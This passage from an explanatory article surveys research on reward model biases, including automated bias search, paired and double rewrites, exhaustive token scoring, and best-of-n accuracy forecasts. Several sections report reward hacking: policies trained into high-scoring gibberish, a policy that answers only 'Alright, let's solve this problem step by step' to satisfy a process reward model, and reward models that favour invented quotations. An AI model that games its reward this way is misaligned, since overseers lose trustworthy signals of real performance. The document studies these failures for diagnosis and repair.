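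A preference can look much stronger in the winners alone than in the pairs. In another version of the experiment, the base policy used "AI" equally often for all prompts. The word appeared in 45.4% of single draws, 65.0% of winners at n = 2, 81.6% at n = 4 and 97.2% at n = 16. A reward model that ranked every response with "AI" above every response without it would reach only 70%, 91% and almost 100%. The observed rates are close enough to these that one might conclude the word mattered more than anything else.

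Hahm and colleagues also varied how much better the responses with "AI" were. When those responses were only slightly better, the word's share rose from 11.0% at n = 1 to 33.2% at n = 16. When quality was about equal, the share didn't rise. Hahm and colleagues retrained the reward model each time, so the result combines a change in the base policy with a change in the scores. The outside reward models give cleaner evidence that a correlation between the word and quality in the base policy is enough to raise the word's share, because their training had nothing to do with that correlation.

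These correlations were introduced deliberately, and the paper does not establish whether ordinary training produces equally strong ones. Weaker ones are plausible, since a language model's more knowledgeable answers may well be longer or cite more sources.

### Searching for biases automatically

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) generates hypotheses from high- and low-scoring samples and tests them with paired edits. It applies this method to Skywork-V2-8B, which is listed as Skywork-Reward in the table above and then ranked first on RewardBench 2. The search runs separately for each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or requests for medical advice, because a preference may exist for only some kinds of prompt.

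1. **Sample and score.** Six open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters write responses to prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores them.
2. **Propose features.** A language model reads several responses to one prompt, sorted by score, and suggests features that are more common among the high-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores before showing them, so that the model thinks it is describing bad responses and looks for faults. After merging similar suggestions, they start with up to 64.
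3. **Test by paired edits.** Another language model adds each feature to sampled responses while changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, picks the better one.
4. **Keep and mutate.** The search keeps features that do well on some combination of a higher reward and a lower opinion from the judge. A language model then writes four variations of each, and the testing starts again, for five rounds in total.
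5. **Validate.** Three language models from different companies edit responses to prompts that the search has not used. Candidates that pass this test and a manual check go on to a final set of new prompts.

The measure of bias for a feature A, written R(A), is the average change in the reward model's score when an edit adds the feature. This is the average treatment effect from the keyword example. J(A) is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the feature, counting ties as half. Wang and colleagues call A a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, so adding the feature must raise the average score while the judge more often prefers the version without it.

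R(A) is an average and J(A) is a win rate, so they can disagree even when the two models have similar preferences. If an edit lowers the score slightly for most responses but raises it a lot for a few, R(A) can be positive even though the reward model usually prefers the original. Calculating the reward model's win rate as well would be useful.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues consider another definition, the average score of sampled responses with the feature minus the average score of those without it. They reject it because rare features are hard to sample. The keyword example shows another problem with it, since the result would depend on what the base policy writes alongside the feature.

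### Ten confirmed biases

The search produced 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. Wang and colleagues confirmed ten of them on the final prompts, requiring clear results from at least two of the three rewriters for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows five of those ten and one candidate that failed. The figures in each cell are for edits by GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in that order.

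| Added feature | Topic | Change in score | Judge's preference for the edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quotation from a named official or agency, with no citation | Made-up events | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% |
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% |
| A claim to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | +0.84, +0.95, +0.57 | 12%, 11%, 12% |
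| A suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% |
| Encouragement to document observations or gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | +1.73, +2.08, −0.17 | 32%, 55%, 11% |
| Long bullet points (not confirmed) | Ideas for TikTok | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% |

Skywork-V2-8B is a Bradley–Terry model, so a rise of 1.2 points means a predicted 77% chance that an annotator would prefer the edited response. Three of the seven unconfirmed candidates reliably raised the score, but the judge didn't clearly rate responses with them as worse. One was ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!", which added about 0.9 points, and the judge chose the versions with and without it equally often.

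The invented quotations could be crude. One prompt asked whether a newspaper had published a correction to a poll. The original response said it couldn't provide such information, and the edited one added that editor-in-chief Jane Doe had said, "That's false." To see whether the problem went beyond quotations, Wang and colleagues wrote a broader feature by hand, the inclusion of specific and subtly false details about the event. Adding these details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the edited version only 16% of the time.

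This result could mean that the reward model favours falsehood itself, or that it rewards specific detail and can't recognize that the details are false. The rewriters had instructions to keep the length roughly the same and not to turn a refusal into an answer, but a sentence with a name and a quotation can still seem more informative than "I can't verify that". Adding true details to responses about real events would help distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, training a language model on these scores would encourage it to invent details.

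### From one typo to triple spaces

None of the original responses checked in the final test had triple spaces between words, so reading the highest-scoring samples would not have revealed this bias. The search reached it from a single response with a typo:

| Round | Feature | Change in score | Judge's preference for the edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
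| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

Typos and doubled words both lowered the reward model's score, so the typo was not evidence of what the model rewards. These features probably survived because they did so badly with the judge. The search keeps a candidate unless another is better on both measures, and no candidate can do better than 0% on the judge's measure. The next mutation happened to produce a candidate that the reward model scored higher.

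Triple spacing also shows why the choice of prompts matters. When Wang and colleagues tested it on all 20 topics, it raised the score by 2.37 points for conspiracy theories and 2.31 for questions about the model's consciousness, but lowered it by 2.20 for Python debugging and 3.68 for workplace emails. The average effect over the 20 topics was only 0.07 points, so a test on an even mixture of prompts would have found almost no effect, even though the effect was large on many topics.

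Turning text into lists changed the reward model's score by an average of 0.02 points on a broad mixture of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 points on everyday how-to questions. A feature that is common among the winning samples for one kind of prompt should therefore be tested on prompts of that kind.

### Which features the search can propose

Wang and colleagues gave a reward model artificial biases to find out what the proposal step misses. They added a fixed bonus to the score if a response opened with a word like "Sure", used section headers or contained a list. They also added random noise to represent everything else that affects a score. Then they checked whether the language model proposed the right feature after seeing the responses and scores.

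The proposals succeeded most often when some responses had the feature and others didn't, and less often when nearly all or nearly none had it. With only ten trials at each point, the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. If a feature has base rate $p$, the chance that exactly one of two responses has it is $2p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 50%. At a base rate of 1%, a reader who sees eight responses has a 92% chance of seeing none with the feature.

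More surprisingly, the language model often proposed the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Wang and colleagues infer that it doesn't strictly look for differences between high- and low-scoring responses. It may mention any noticeable feature, such as a list that only some responses have. This helps find candidates, but a proposal is weak evidence of a preference until a paired edit confirms it.

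Mutation can reach features that the samples don't contain, as it did with triple spacing. To measure its value, Wang and colleagues compared the five-round search with a three-round version and with a single round that tested a large set of suggestions and kept the best. They call the single round "best-of-N", but N is the number of hypotheses about the reward model, not the number of responses drawn for a prompt. All three versions tested 320 features per topic. The five-round search gave the best results and the single round the worst, but they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any features that passed validation.

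He and colleagues used a similar combination of proposals and edits on 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, and identified six possible faults. To repair reward models, they had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response in each training pair to include one of the faults while keeping its substance, then trained the reward model to keep scoring the other response higher. This reduces the fault only if the rewritten response differs in the intended way. If GPT-4o also leaves traces of its own style, the reward model may learn to penalize those instead.

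### What else a rewrite changes

Language models rarely change only what they are told to change. In an example from Reber and colleagues, a reward model gave a score of −7.6 to a film review that started with a vowel and was full of typos. They asked GPT-4o to make the review start with a consonant and change nothing else, but GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

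Their solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that starts with a vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. The original and the second rewrite both start with a vowel, but the second rewrite has no typos, so it makes a fairer comparison with the first rewrite. For a response that has the feature, the estimate is

$$r(\text{feature removed, then restored}) - r(\text{feature removed}).$$

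Reber and colleagues tested this by adding typos only to reviews that start with a vowel. As they added more, both the simple comparison of averages and the single rewrite showed an increasingly negative effect of starting with a vowel. The double rewrite's estimate stayed close to zero, which is almost certainly correct. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost them about $60.

This affects the Skywork results, because Wang and colleagues mostly compared the original response with a single rewrite. Their definition calls for rewriting both versions, but they skipped the second rewrite to save money, since most original responses already lacked the features. Any general improvement the rewriter made would therefore count in favour of the feature. The comparison can also understate a feature's effect. For example, 33% of the original responses about conspiracy theories already praised the user's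 vigilance, so adding praise changed those responses less than it would have changed responses without any.

Double rewriting works if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score. This may not hold for length, because a rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove facts when it shortens one. The estimated effect of length would then include the value of the facts. Adding a feature to responses that lack it can also have a different effect from removing it from responses that have it, so it makes sense to test a feature found among best-of-n winners both ways, by removing it from the winners and adding it to ordinary responses from the same pools.

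Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length with double rewriting than with simple averages. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of using simple averages. But some reward models do respond to length when the answer stays the same. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used a language model to expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 171 words to 477. An older reward model scored the correct solutions above wrong answers much more often when the solutions were longer. Several newer models did so less often when the solutions were longer, which suggests that attempts to remove a preference for long answers had gone too far.

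Fein and colleagues also found that reward models systematically favour or penalize the writing styles of particular language models. An edited response may therefore score differently just because another model edited it. Using three rewriters, as Wang and colleagues did, makes it less likely that one model's style explains a result, but it doesn't remove changes that all three tend to make, such as fixing typos.

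The score change for an individual response often depended on which of the three rewriters edited it. The correlation between any two rewriters' score changes was only about 0.5, so a single edited pair is poor evidence. GPT-5 mini, the only rewriter used during the search, gave the largest effect for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about six expected by chance. The search had probably selected some features partly because they worked well with GPT-5 mini's edits. Long bullet points for TikTok ideas seem to be an example, since they raised the score by 6.37 points with GPT-5 mini and by less than 1 point with the other rewriters.

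Some features can be tested without a rewriter, because a short program can insert triple spaces, delete a heading or add a fixed phrase without changing anything else. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct answers, and found that the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The added phrase almost certainly caused the drop, although the effect may be limited to that wording.

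### A judge with its own preferences

A paired edit can show that a reward model favours a feature, but not that the preference is wrong. Wang and colleagues left that judgement mostly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a manual check afterwards. Some of the results are debatable. One user believed that the rapper Tupac had faked his death, and the original response was "I can't help with that. Is there anything else I can help you with?" The edited version also suggested seeing a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress. Some people would find this addition patronizing, while others would find it kinder than a bare refusal.

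In the human survey by Hahm and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and people chose the same response as the best of four 54% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. GPT-4.1 ranked the response that people considered best above the one they considered worst 75% of the time. Many of those responses differed greatly in quality, so agreement could be lower for small edits.

The search also misses any bad feature that the judge and the reward model both rate highly, because it reports a feature only if the judge rates it poorly. Both may have been trained on human preferences, which makes shared biases fairly likely. People could help find these features by comparing a sample of the edited pairs, including pairs for features that the judge approved of.

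## Scoring every token, including those a model would never write

Best-of-n depends on a base policy to supply the text, and so do most searches that use paired edits. In 2025, Christian and colleagues dropped the base policy. They gave a reward model a question that calls for a one-word answer and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the response, which was about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. These vocabularies include word fragments, emoji, pieces of code and control characters, so most of the "answers" are ones no language model would give.

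The ranking doesn't depend on chance or sampling temperature, and its top entry is certain to be the highest-scoring one-token response. The computation is manageable, since it takes 256,000 short evaluations, the same number as scoring 4,000 pools of 64 responses. Scoring every two-token response would take about 65 billion evaluations, so exhaustive scoring stops at one token.

### What the full rankings showed

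The study covered ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on the original RewardBench leaderboard. The main question was about the greatest thing ever, on which a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model had split between "Love" and "Freedom". The Gemma-based model also gave very high scores to "felicity" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

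The same two models differed even more in which tokens they scored lowest. For the Gemma-based model these were mostly slurs and words for violence, and for the Llama-based model they were mostly code fragments such as `.assertFalse`. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness had more effect on the Gemma-based model and training for helpfulness had more effect on the Llama-based one. But both models learned from the same preference data, so the difference probably has more to do with what each network had already learned.

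The researchers compared the reward models' rankings with a human ranking of more than 7,000 things, people and concepts, which came from pairwise votes by visitors to the website EloEverything. Kendall's τ between two reward models averaged 0.55, which means they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. Between a reward model and the human ranking, it averaged 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for another, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another. The human comparison is rough, because the website's visitors are not a representative sample and they saw pictures as well as words.

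In all ten models, scores were more spread out among high-scoring tokens than among low-scoring ones. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model, the best token scored about seven standard deviations above the average and the worst only about three below. This is partly expected, because almost every token is a nonsensical answer and only a few are good ones. But the pattern also appeared in ordinary words with a known emotional tone. In eight of the ten models, scores rose faster with tone among positive words than among negative ones.

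Changing "greatest" to "worst" shifted this sensitivity towards negative words, although only five of the ten models showed the reversal individually. Many tokens scored badly for both questions, while "depends" and "impossible" scored well for both, so a low score for "greatest" doesn't show that a reward model rates something as bad.

Frequent words tended to score higher than rare ones, which Christian and colleagues compare to people's liking for familiar things. When the question asked for the best thing ever, the effect was statistically clear in all ten models, but in only two after the researchers adjusted for positive words being more common. For the worst thing ever, the adjustment raised the count from seven to eight. The reward models may have kept some of the pretrained models' preference for common words, and common words may also be more sensible answers.

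Some terms for racial, religious and other identity groups scored very low. On the EloEverything list, people ranked one term for a racial group around 200th, while the reward models placed it around 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues think that such terms appear too often in the unsafe responses that annotators reject. One model gave very low scores to answers containing the name of a religious group, on both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. This suggests that the model penalizes any mention of the group, which could teach a language model to avoid the subject. A pool of sampled answers to these questions would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because language models hardly ever answer them with the name of a group. The problem would be easier to see with prompts whose right answer is the group's name.

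### Longer strings by gradient search

For longer responses, Christian and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm other researchers developed to find text that makes a language model ignore its safety training. It can start from any string, such as a row of x's. It uses the gradient of the reward model's score to estimate roughly how much each possible token swap would change the score, then tries some of the promising swaps, keeps the best and repeats. Because it only swaps tokens, the length stays fixed.

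In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model, the best single token had scored 4.6. The three-token search reached 9.4 with `** LIFE.`, where the asterisks are code for bold type. When the prompt asked for the best thing ever without the one-word restriction, the search produced "Ultimate answer & undervalued: authentic Love. Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which also had asterisks for bold type and scored 9.7. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, one of the highest-scoring strings ended with "This famous response WINS!" These strings are ungrammatical, but they contain recognizable warmth, emphasis and praise for the answer itself. The lowest-scoring strings, with scores down to −17.0, were mostly code fragments.

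The search may not find the highest-scoring string, and its result depends partly on the starting text. When it started from a statement that there is no objectively best thing, it ended with a garbled version of the same opinion, which scored 9.3. A feature should therefore recur in searches from several starting points before it counts as a likely preference, which a paired edit can then test.

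### Differences inherited from the pretrained model

In their January 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues examined where the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" came from. They used a psychologists' dictionary of words for agency (individual goals, such as success and ability) and communion (relationships, such as family and friendship). The same ten reward models scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They measured the median rank of each group.

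For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the negative questions, both differences reversed. The effects were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

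This comparison alone can't establish the cause. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the six Llama-based models had more than 8 billion, so size could have contributed. Christian and colleagues also looked at the language models the reward models were built on. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B differed in the same direction as the reward models in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words. This difference appeared in both the chat versions and the pretrained versions, which had not yet been trained on human preferences.

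They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. Training with a KL penalty raises the probability of high-reward responses, so the log ratio of two models' probabilities indicates what reward would turn one into the other. Very improbable tokens can have enormous ratios, so the measure weights each ratio by the token's average probability:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

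Here p and q are the token's probabilities under the Gemma and Llama models. As a check, they trained a version of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and those ten words were the top tokens under this measure. With Llama 3.2 3B and the original Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" scored highest, and only a formatting symbol scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models, which had from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

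The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves, using the same data and settings and changing only the starting model. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap in agency and communion rankings narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. On a different dataset, removing most of the gap between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 comparisons. A Qwen-based model favoured communion even more and still differed from the other two after that much data.

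A pool of ordinary model-written answers, scored by both reward models, could also have revealed some of this difference. Christian and colleagues list the most likely first tokens of Gemma's chat models for the "greatest thing" question, which include "Love", "Life" and "Hope". Exhaustive scoring let the researchers measure hundreds of words without needing a language model to produce them.

### A response that appears once in a billion

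Suppose a base policy answers "sonder" to the "greatest thing" question once in a billion draws. Even if the reward model scored "sonder" above every other response, the ceiling $1-(1-p)^n$ means it would win only about one pool in 16 million at n = 64, and one in a million at n = 1,000. An even chance of seeing it would take about 693 million draws, or 693,000 prompts at 1,000 draws each if the word is equally rare for all of them. Scoring every token would find it in at most 256,000 evaluations.

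Whether the score matters is a separate question, because that ceiling doesn't apply to training. Reinforcement learning often subtracts a penalty of λ points for each nat of KL divergence from the base policy. In the notation of the earlier sections, the policy with the best possible result is

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

If all other responses have the same score, a response with base rate p makes up half of this policy's output when its score is λ log(1/p) higher than theirs. The table uses an illustrative penalty of 0.1 points per nat.

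| Base rate of the response | log(1/p), in nats | Advantage needed for half the output | Chance that 1,000 draws contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 6.9 | 0.7 points | 63% |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 1.4 points | 0.1% |
| One in a billion | 20.7 | 2.1 points | 0.0001% |
| e^−1,340 | 1,340 | 134 points | Effectively zero |

As a response gets rarer, its chance of appearing in a pool falls in proportion to its base rate, but the advantage it needs grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. A one-in-a-billion response needs three times the advantage of a one-in-a-thousand response. This is the best argument for looking beyond samples, since a response that would never appear in a pool of moderate size could still make up half of the optimal policy's output.

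But a high score is not enough, because the response has to outscore the ordinary alternatives. In the Gemma-based model, "sonder" scored 4.2 and the more common "love" scored 4.3, so training to the optimum would never make "sonder" the usual answer.

The last row of the table comes from a gradient search by Kwa and colleagues on Starling 7B-alpha. Their highest-scoring string had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama 7B-chat, or roughly one chance in 10^582, and scored only 1.9 points above the chat model's average. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.4 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average score by 0.02 points. Even if every other response had the average score, the string would become common only with a penalty below about 0.0014 points per nat. A developer using a normal penalty can safely ignore such a string.

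### Whether training gets there

The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may never find. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own samples, so it can reach a one-in-a-billion response only if more common responses leading toward it also earn higher scores. Training can also move the policy much further than the formula suggests when the penalty is tiny or absent.

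Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, turned the penalty off. They attacked Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model in which Wang and colleagues had confirmed ten biases. A language model wrote a response, a fixed random permutation replaced each token with another, and the reward model scored the resulting gibberish. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring outputs more likely. The gibberish's average score rose from −18.2 before training to 43.8 after it, while reference answers from GPT-5 averaged 17.5. After training, all 800 test responses outscored the reference answer for their prompt.

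The reward model gives extreme scores to particular nonsense, which the attack found without access to the model's gradients. Completely random tokens, by contrast, averaged −3.4. Scoring each token on its own can also miss severe failures, because short strings don't necessarily expose them. In a variant of the attack that used mismatched vocabularies, cutting the responses from 2,048 to 1,792 tokens lowered the average score from above 30 to about 7.

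This is clear evidence that training can exploit regions that the reward model never learned to evaluate. It's weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the permutation forced the search to start from gibberish, while an ordinary policy starts from readable text. A KL penalty would also heavily penalize such outputs. If each of 2,048 tokens of gibberish added just one nat of KL, a 26-point advantage over GPT-5's answers would outweigh the penalty only if the penalty were below about 0.013 points per nat.

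Gradient search can also miss the weakness that training exploits. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) compared gradient search and training as ways to exploit process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. They used gradient search to look for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the tokens raised a small Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92, but lowered a larger Qwen model's from 0.29 to 0.25.

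The Qwen reward model appeared robust, yet reinforcement learning pushed its score to 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to reply only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mistake for the reward model to detect. The gradient search probably couldn't have found this trick, because it added tokens to solutions but left their flawed steps in place. A large pool of ordinary samples might have revealed it, since the sentence is a normal way to begin an answer and only stopping there is unusual.

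*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a similar collapse when a language model acted as the judge during training. The trained model stopped answering questions and produced generic responses with no content. In both cases, training led to degenerate outputs that were still readable text.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for both sides in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. For Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, one of the ten models in the exhaustive study, human judges agreed that this attack had found a real error in every pair they checked. Ordinary training, on the reward alone, produced such errors in only 20% of pairs, even when run for three times as many steps as gave the best results. In a separate test with a gold reward model, responses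 from ordinary training were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Ordinary training therefore seems to miss many of the worst failures, at least over that number of steps.

Repairing those failures still helped. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs with the adversarial response marked as worse and retrained the reward model. Reinforcement learning then kept improving the language model for two to three times as many steps as before. The reward model's RewardBench score rose by less than one point, so ordinary accuracy would hardly have shown the benefit. Some of the gain may come from training on more bad responses of any kind, because a simpler method that adds responses to unrelated prompts also did well.

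A search can also take account of how likely the text is. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), a language model proposes likely next tokens, and the search chooses among them by weighing the reward against each token's probability, because optimizing the reward alone may produce incoherent text. To find bad responses with high scores, the search uses a language model trained on reversed preferences. For inspecting a reward model, this kind of search complements best-of-n better than unrestricted gradient search does, because it can find responses too rare to appear in a pool of samples while still favouring text that a language model could plausibly write.

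## Predicting what a larger n would show

A pool of N responses gives best-of-n estimates for any n up to N. Larger values of n require extrapolation. Gao and colleagues successfully forecast average gold rewards at n = 60,000 from results up to n = 1,000, but they had a gold score for every response. Someone inspecting a reward model usually has only the model's scores, and wants to know what kind of text would win as well as how high it would score.

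### Averages are a poor guide to the top

The winner of a large pool comes from the upper tail of the score distribution, the small share of responses with very high scores. Suppose a tenth of the base policy's responses turn into broken text that scores −100. The average score drops by about ten points, but the winners hardly change, because best-of-64 works much like best-of-58 did before.

Spread matters much more. Suppose two kinds of response are equally common and have the same average score, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1.2. The kind with the wider spread makes up 68% of the responses scoring 2 or more above the average, and 93% of those scoring 4 or more above. With 64 samples of each kind, this difference in spread would be hard to tell from chance.

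### Correct and incorrect answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* applies this reasoning to problems whose answers are right or wrong. Correct and incorrect responses to a problem have separate score distributions, and best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct response outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one.

At n = 2 the result depends on ordinary pairwise accuracy. Let p be the share of the base policy's responses that are correct, and q the probability that a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one. Two draws produce a correct winner if both are correct, or if only one is and it scores higher. The gain over a single draw is therefore

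$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)q - p = p(1-p)(2q-1),$$

which is positive whenever q is above one half.

For very large n, accuracy depends only on the upper tails of the reward distributions. The paper uses extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest of many draws, to show that accuracy tends to 100% if the correct responses have the heavier upper tail and to 0% if the incorrect ones do. If both distributions are Gaussian, the one with the larger standard deviation has the heavier tail, whatever their means. Combining the first step with the eventual limit gives four phases.

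| From n = 1 to n = 2 | As n grows without end | Typical curve | Gaussian scores of correct answers, compared with incorrect ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises | Tends to 100% | Steady improvement | Higher average, wider spread |
| Accuracy falls | Tends to 100% | Fall, then recovery | Lower average, wider spread |
| Accuracy rises | Tends to 0% | Rise, then fall | Higher average, narrower spread |
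| Accuracy falls | Tends to 0% | Steady decline | Lower average, narrower spread |

As an example of a rise and fall, suppose half the answers are correct. Their scores average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. This reward model gives the correct answer the higher score in 80% of correct–incorrect pairs.

| n | Winners that are correct |
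|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 16 | 76% |
| 64 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 27% |

As in the earlier example of right and wrong answers, the share of correct responses falls at the highest scores, from 79% at a score of about 2.7 to 60% at 4.5 and 15% at 6. The reward model is the same at n = 16 and n = 10,000, and its pairwise accuracy does not predict the fall.

The largest of n Gaussian draws is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. Setting this equal for correct answers (subscript c) and incorrect ones (subscript w) gives an estimate of where the incorrect answers catch up:

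$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

The paper calls this a rough scale, not the exact best n, although it matched the best n well in the paper's simulations. In the example above it gives 90, which is far from both the n where accuracy peaks (about 11) and the n where incorrect winners become as common as correct ones (about 1,000).

The formula is also very sensitive to the standard deviations. Estimating the incorrect answers' standard deviation as 1.4 instead of 1.5 would give an $n^\star$ of about 1,130, while estimating it as 1.6 would give 23.

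### Estimating the risk from scores alone

An inspector who doesn't know which answers are correct can't measure the two distributions separately. The paper proposes a stopping rule that guesses them from the scores:

1. Draw at least 32 responses and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two Gaussian distributions to the scores.
3. Treat the component with the higher average as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones.
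4. If the lower component has the larger standard deviation, calculate $n^\star$ from the fitted values.
5. Stop once the number of responses drawn has reached $n^\star$. Otherwise draw more and repeat, up to the planned budget.

The researchers tested the rule on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 responses for each pair. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming, and six reward models scored the responses. Correct answers had the higher average score on 89% of problems. On 71%, the scores of incorrect answers also had the larger variance, which for Gaussian scores means accuracy must eventually fall as n grows.

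Yet accuracy over all the problems mostly kept rising. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192. Accuracy may not fall until n is far larger than anyone could sample in practice. With the paper's overall statistics for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the formula gives an $n^\star$ a little above 100 for this reward model. For Skywork-V2-8B, from the same developer, it gives an $n^\star$ in the billions or higher.

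In cases where accuracy fell, which the researchers analysed separately, accuracy with the Qwen-based model dropped from 16.2% at n = 256 to 4.9% at n = 8,192. The stopping rule raised the 4.9% only to 8.6%. Across all problems, it saved 28% of the samples and left accuracy almost unchanged. Part of the drop at large n may be an artefact. When n is 8,192 and the full pool has 10,000 responses, the highest-scoring response decides most of the simulated draws. If the researchers chose these cases because accuracy fell, they would have included problems where that response happened to be wrong.

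The rule's two components also need not be correct and incorrect answers; they could be long and short answers, or answers and refusals. The Gaussian shape is doubtful too. For mathematics answers written by Pythia-12B and scored by Skywork-V2-8B, a Gaussian passed a standard test of fit on only 40% of problems for the correct answers and 45% for the incorrect ones. The researchers acknowledge that their theory describes very large n, and that identifying the phase accurately from real data at finite n is still an open problem.

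The rule is therefore more useful to an inspector as a warning than as a forecast. If the scores split into a narrow high group and a broad low group, the highest-scoring responses in the broad group are worth reading, because best-of-n may mostly select responses like them at larger n.

### Measured turning points

Some accuracy curves start to fall at a moderate n. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 answers to each GSM8K problem and selected among them with each of three reward models. Accuracy rose and then fell with all three. With OASST, the reward model they studied most closely, it peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by n = 512. Accuracy also fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

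Yu and colleagues think the high scores at large n come from responses unlike those the reward model can judge reliably. To test this, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of the language model's ordinary responses. The network's errors are larger on unusual responses, so they subtracted its error from the reward score. Accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 rose to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, choosing the most ordinary response and ignoring the reward score gave 22.1%, so selecting by reward score at that n was much worse than not using the reward model at all.

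Some of the fall may be due to formatting. The prompt in the paper's examples asked for the final number after a special marker. One response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 contained a long, wrong calculation and no marker. A shorter, correct response to another problem was in the right format but ranked 976th. The penalty favours both the usual format and sound reasoning, so its success doesn't show which of the two the reward model gave too little weight.

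In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) found a wider range of curves. They used a large reward model as the gold standard and trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 of its comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels flipped. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the gold reward rose and then fell as n grew. With others it fell from the start, so the best choice was a single random response. In a few cases it stayed flat or fell at small and moderate n, then rose at large n, which the researchers call "reward grokking". The rise and fall was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data.

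A curve that has only risen so far can therefore still fall, and one that has only fallen can recover. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that would limit these possibilities, according to which the average of any bounded true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point. This is too strong as stated, because in the earlier example where one response in a thousand gets 20 extra points, the gold reward rises, falls and then recovers. Capping the gold reward at some large value would make it bounded without changing this pattern.

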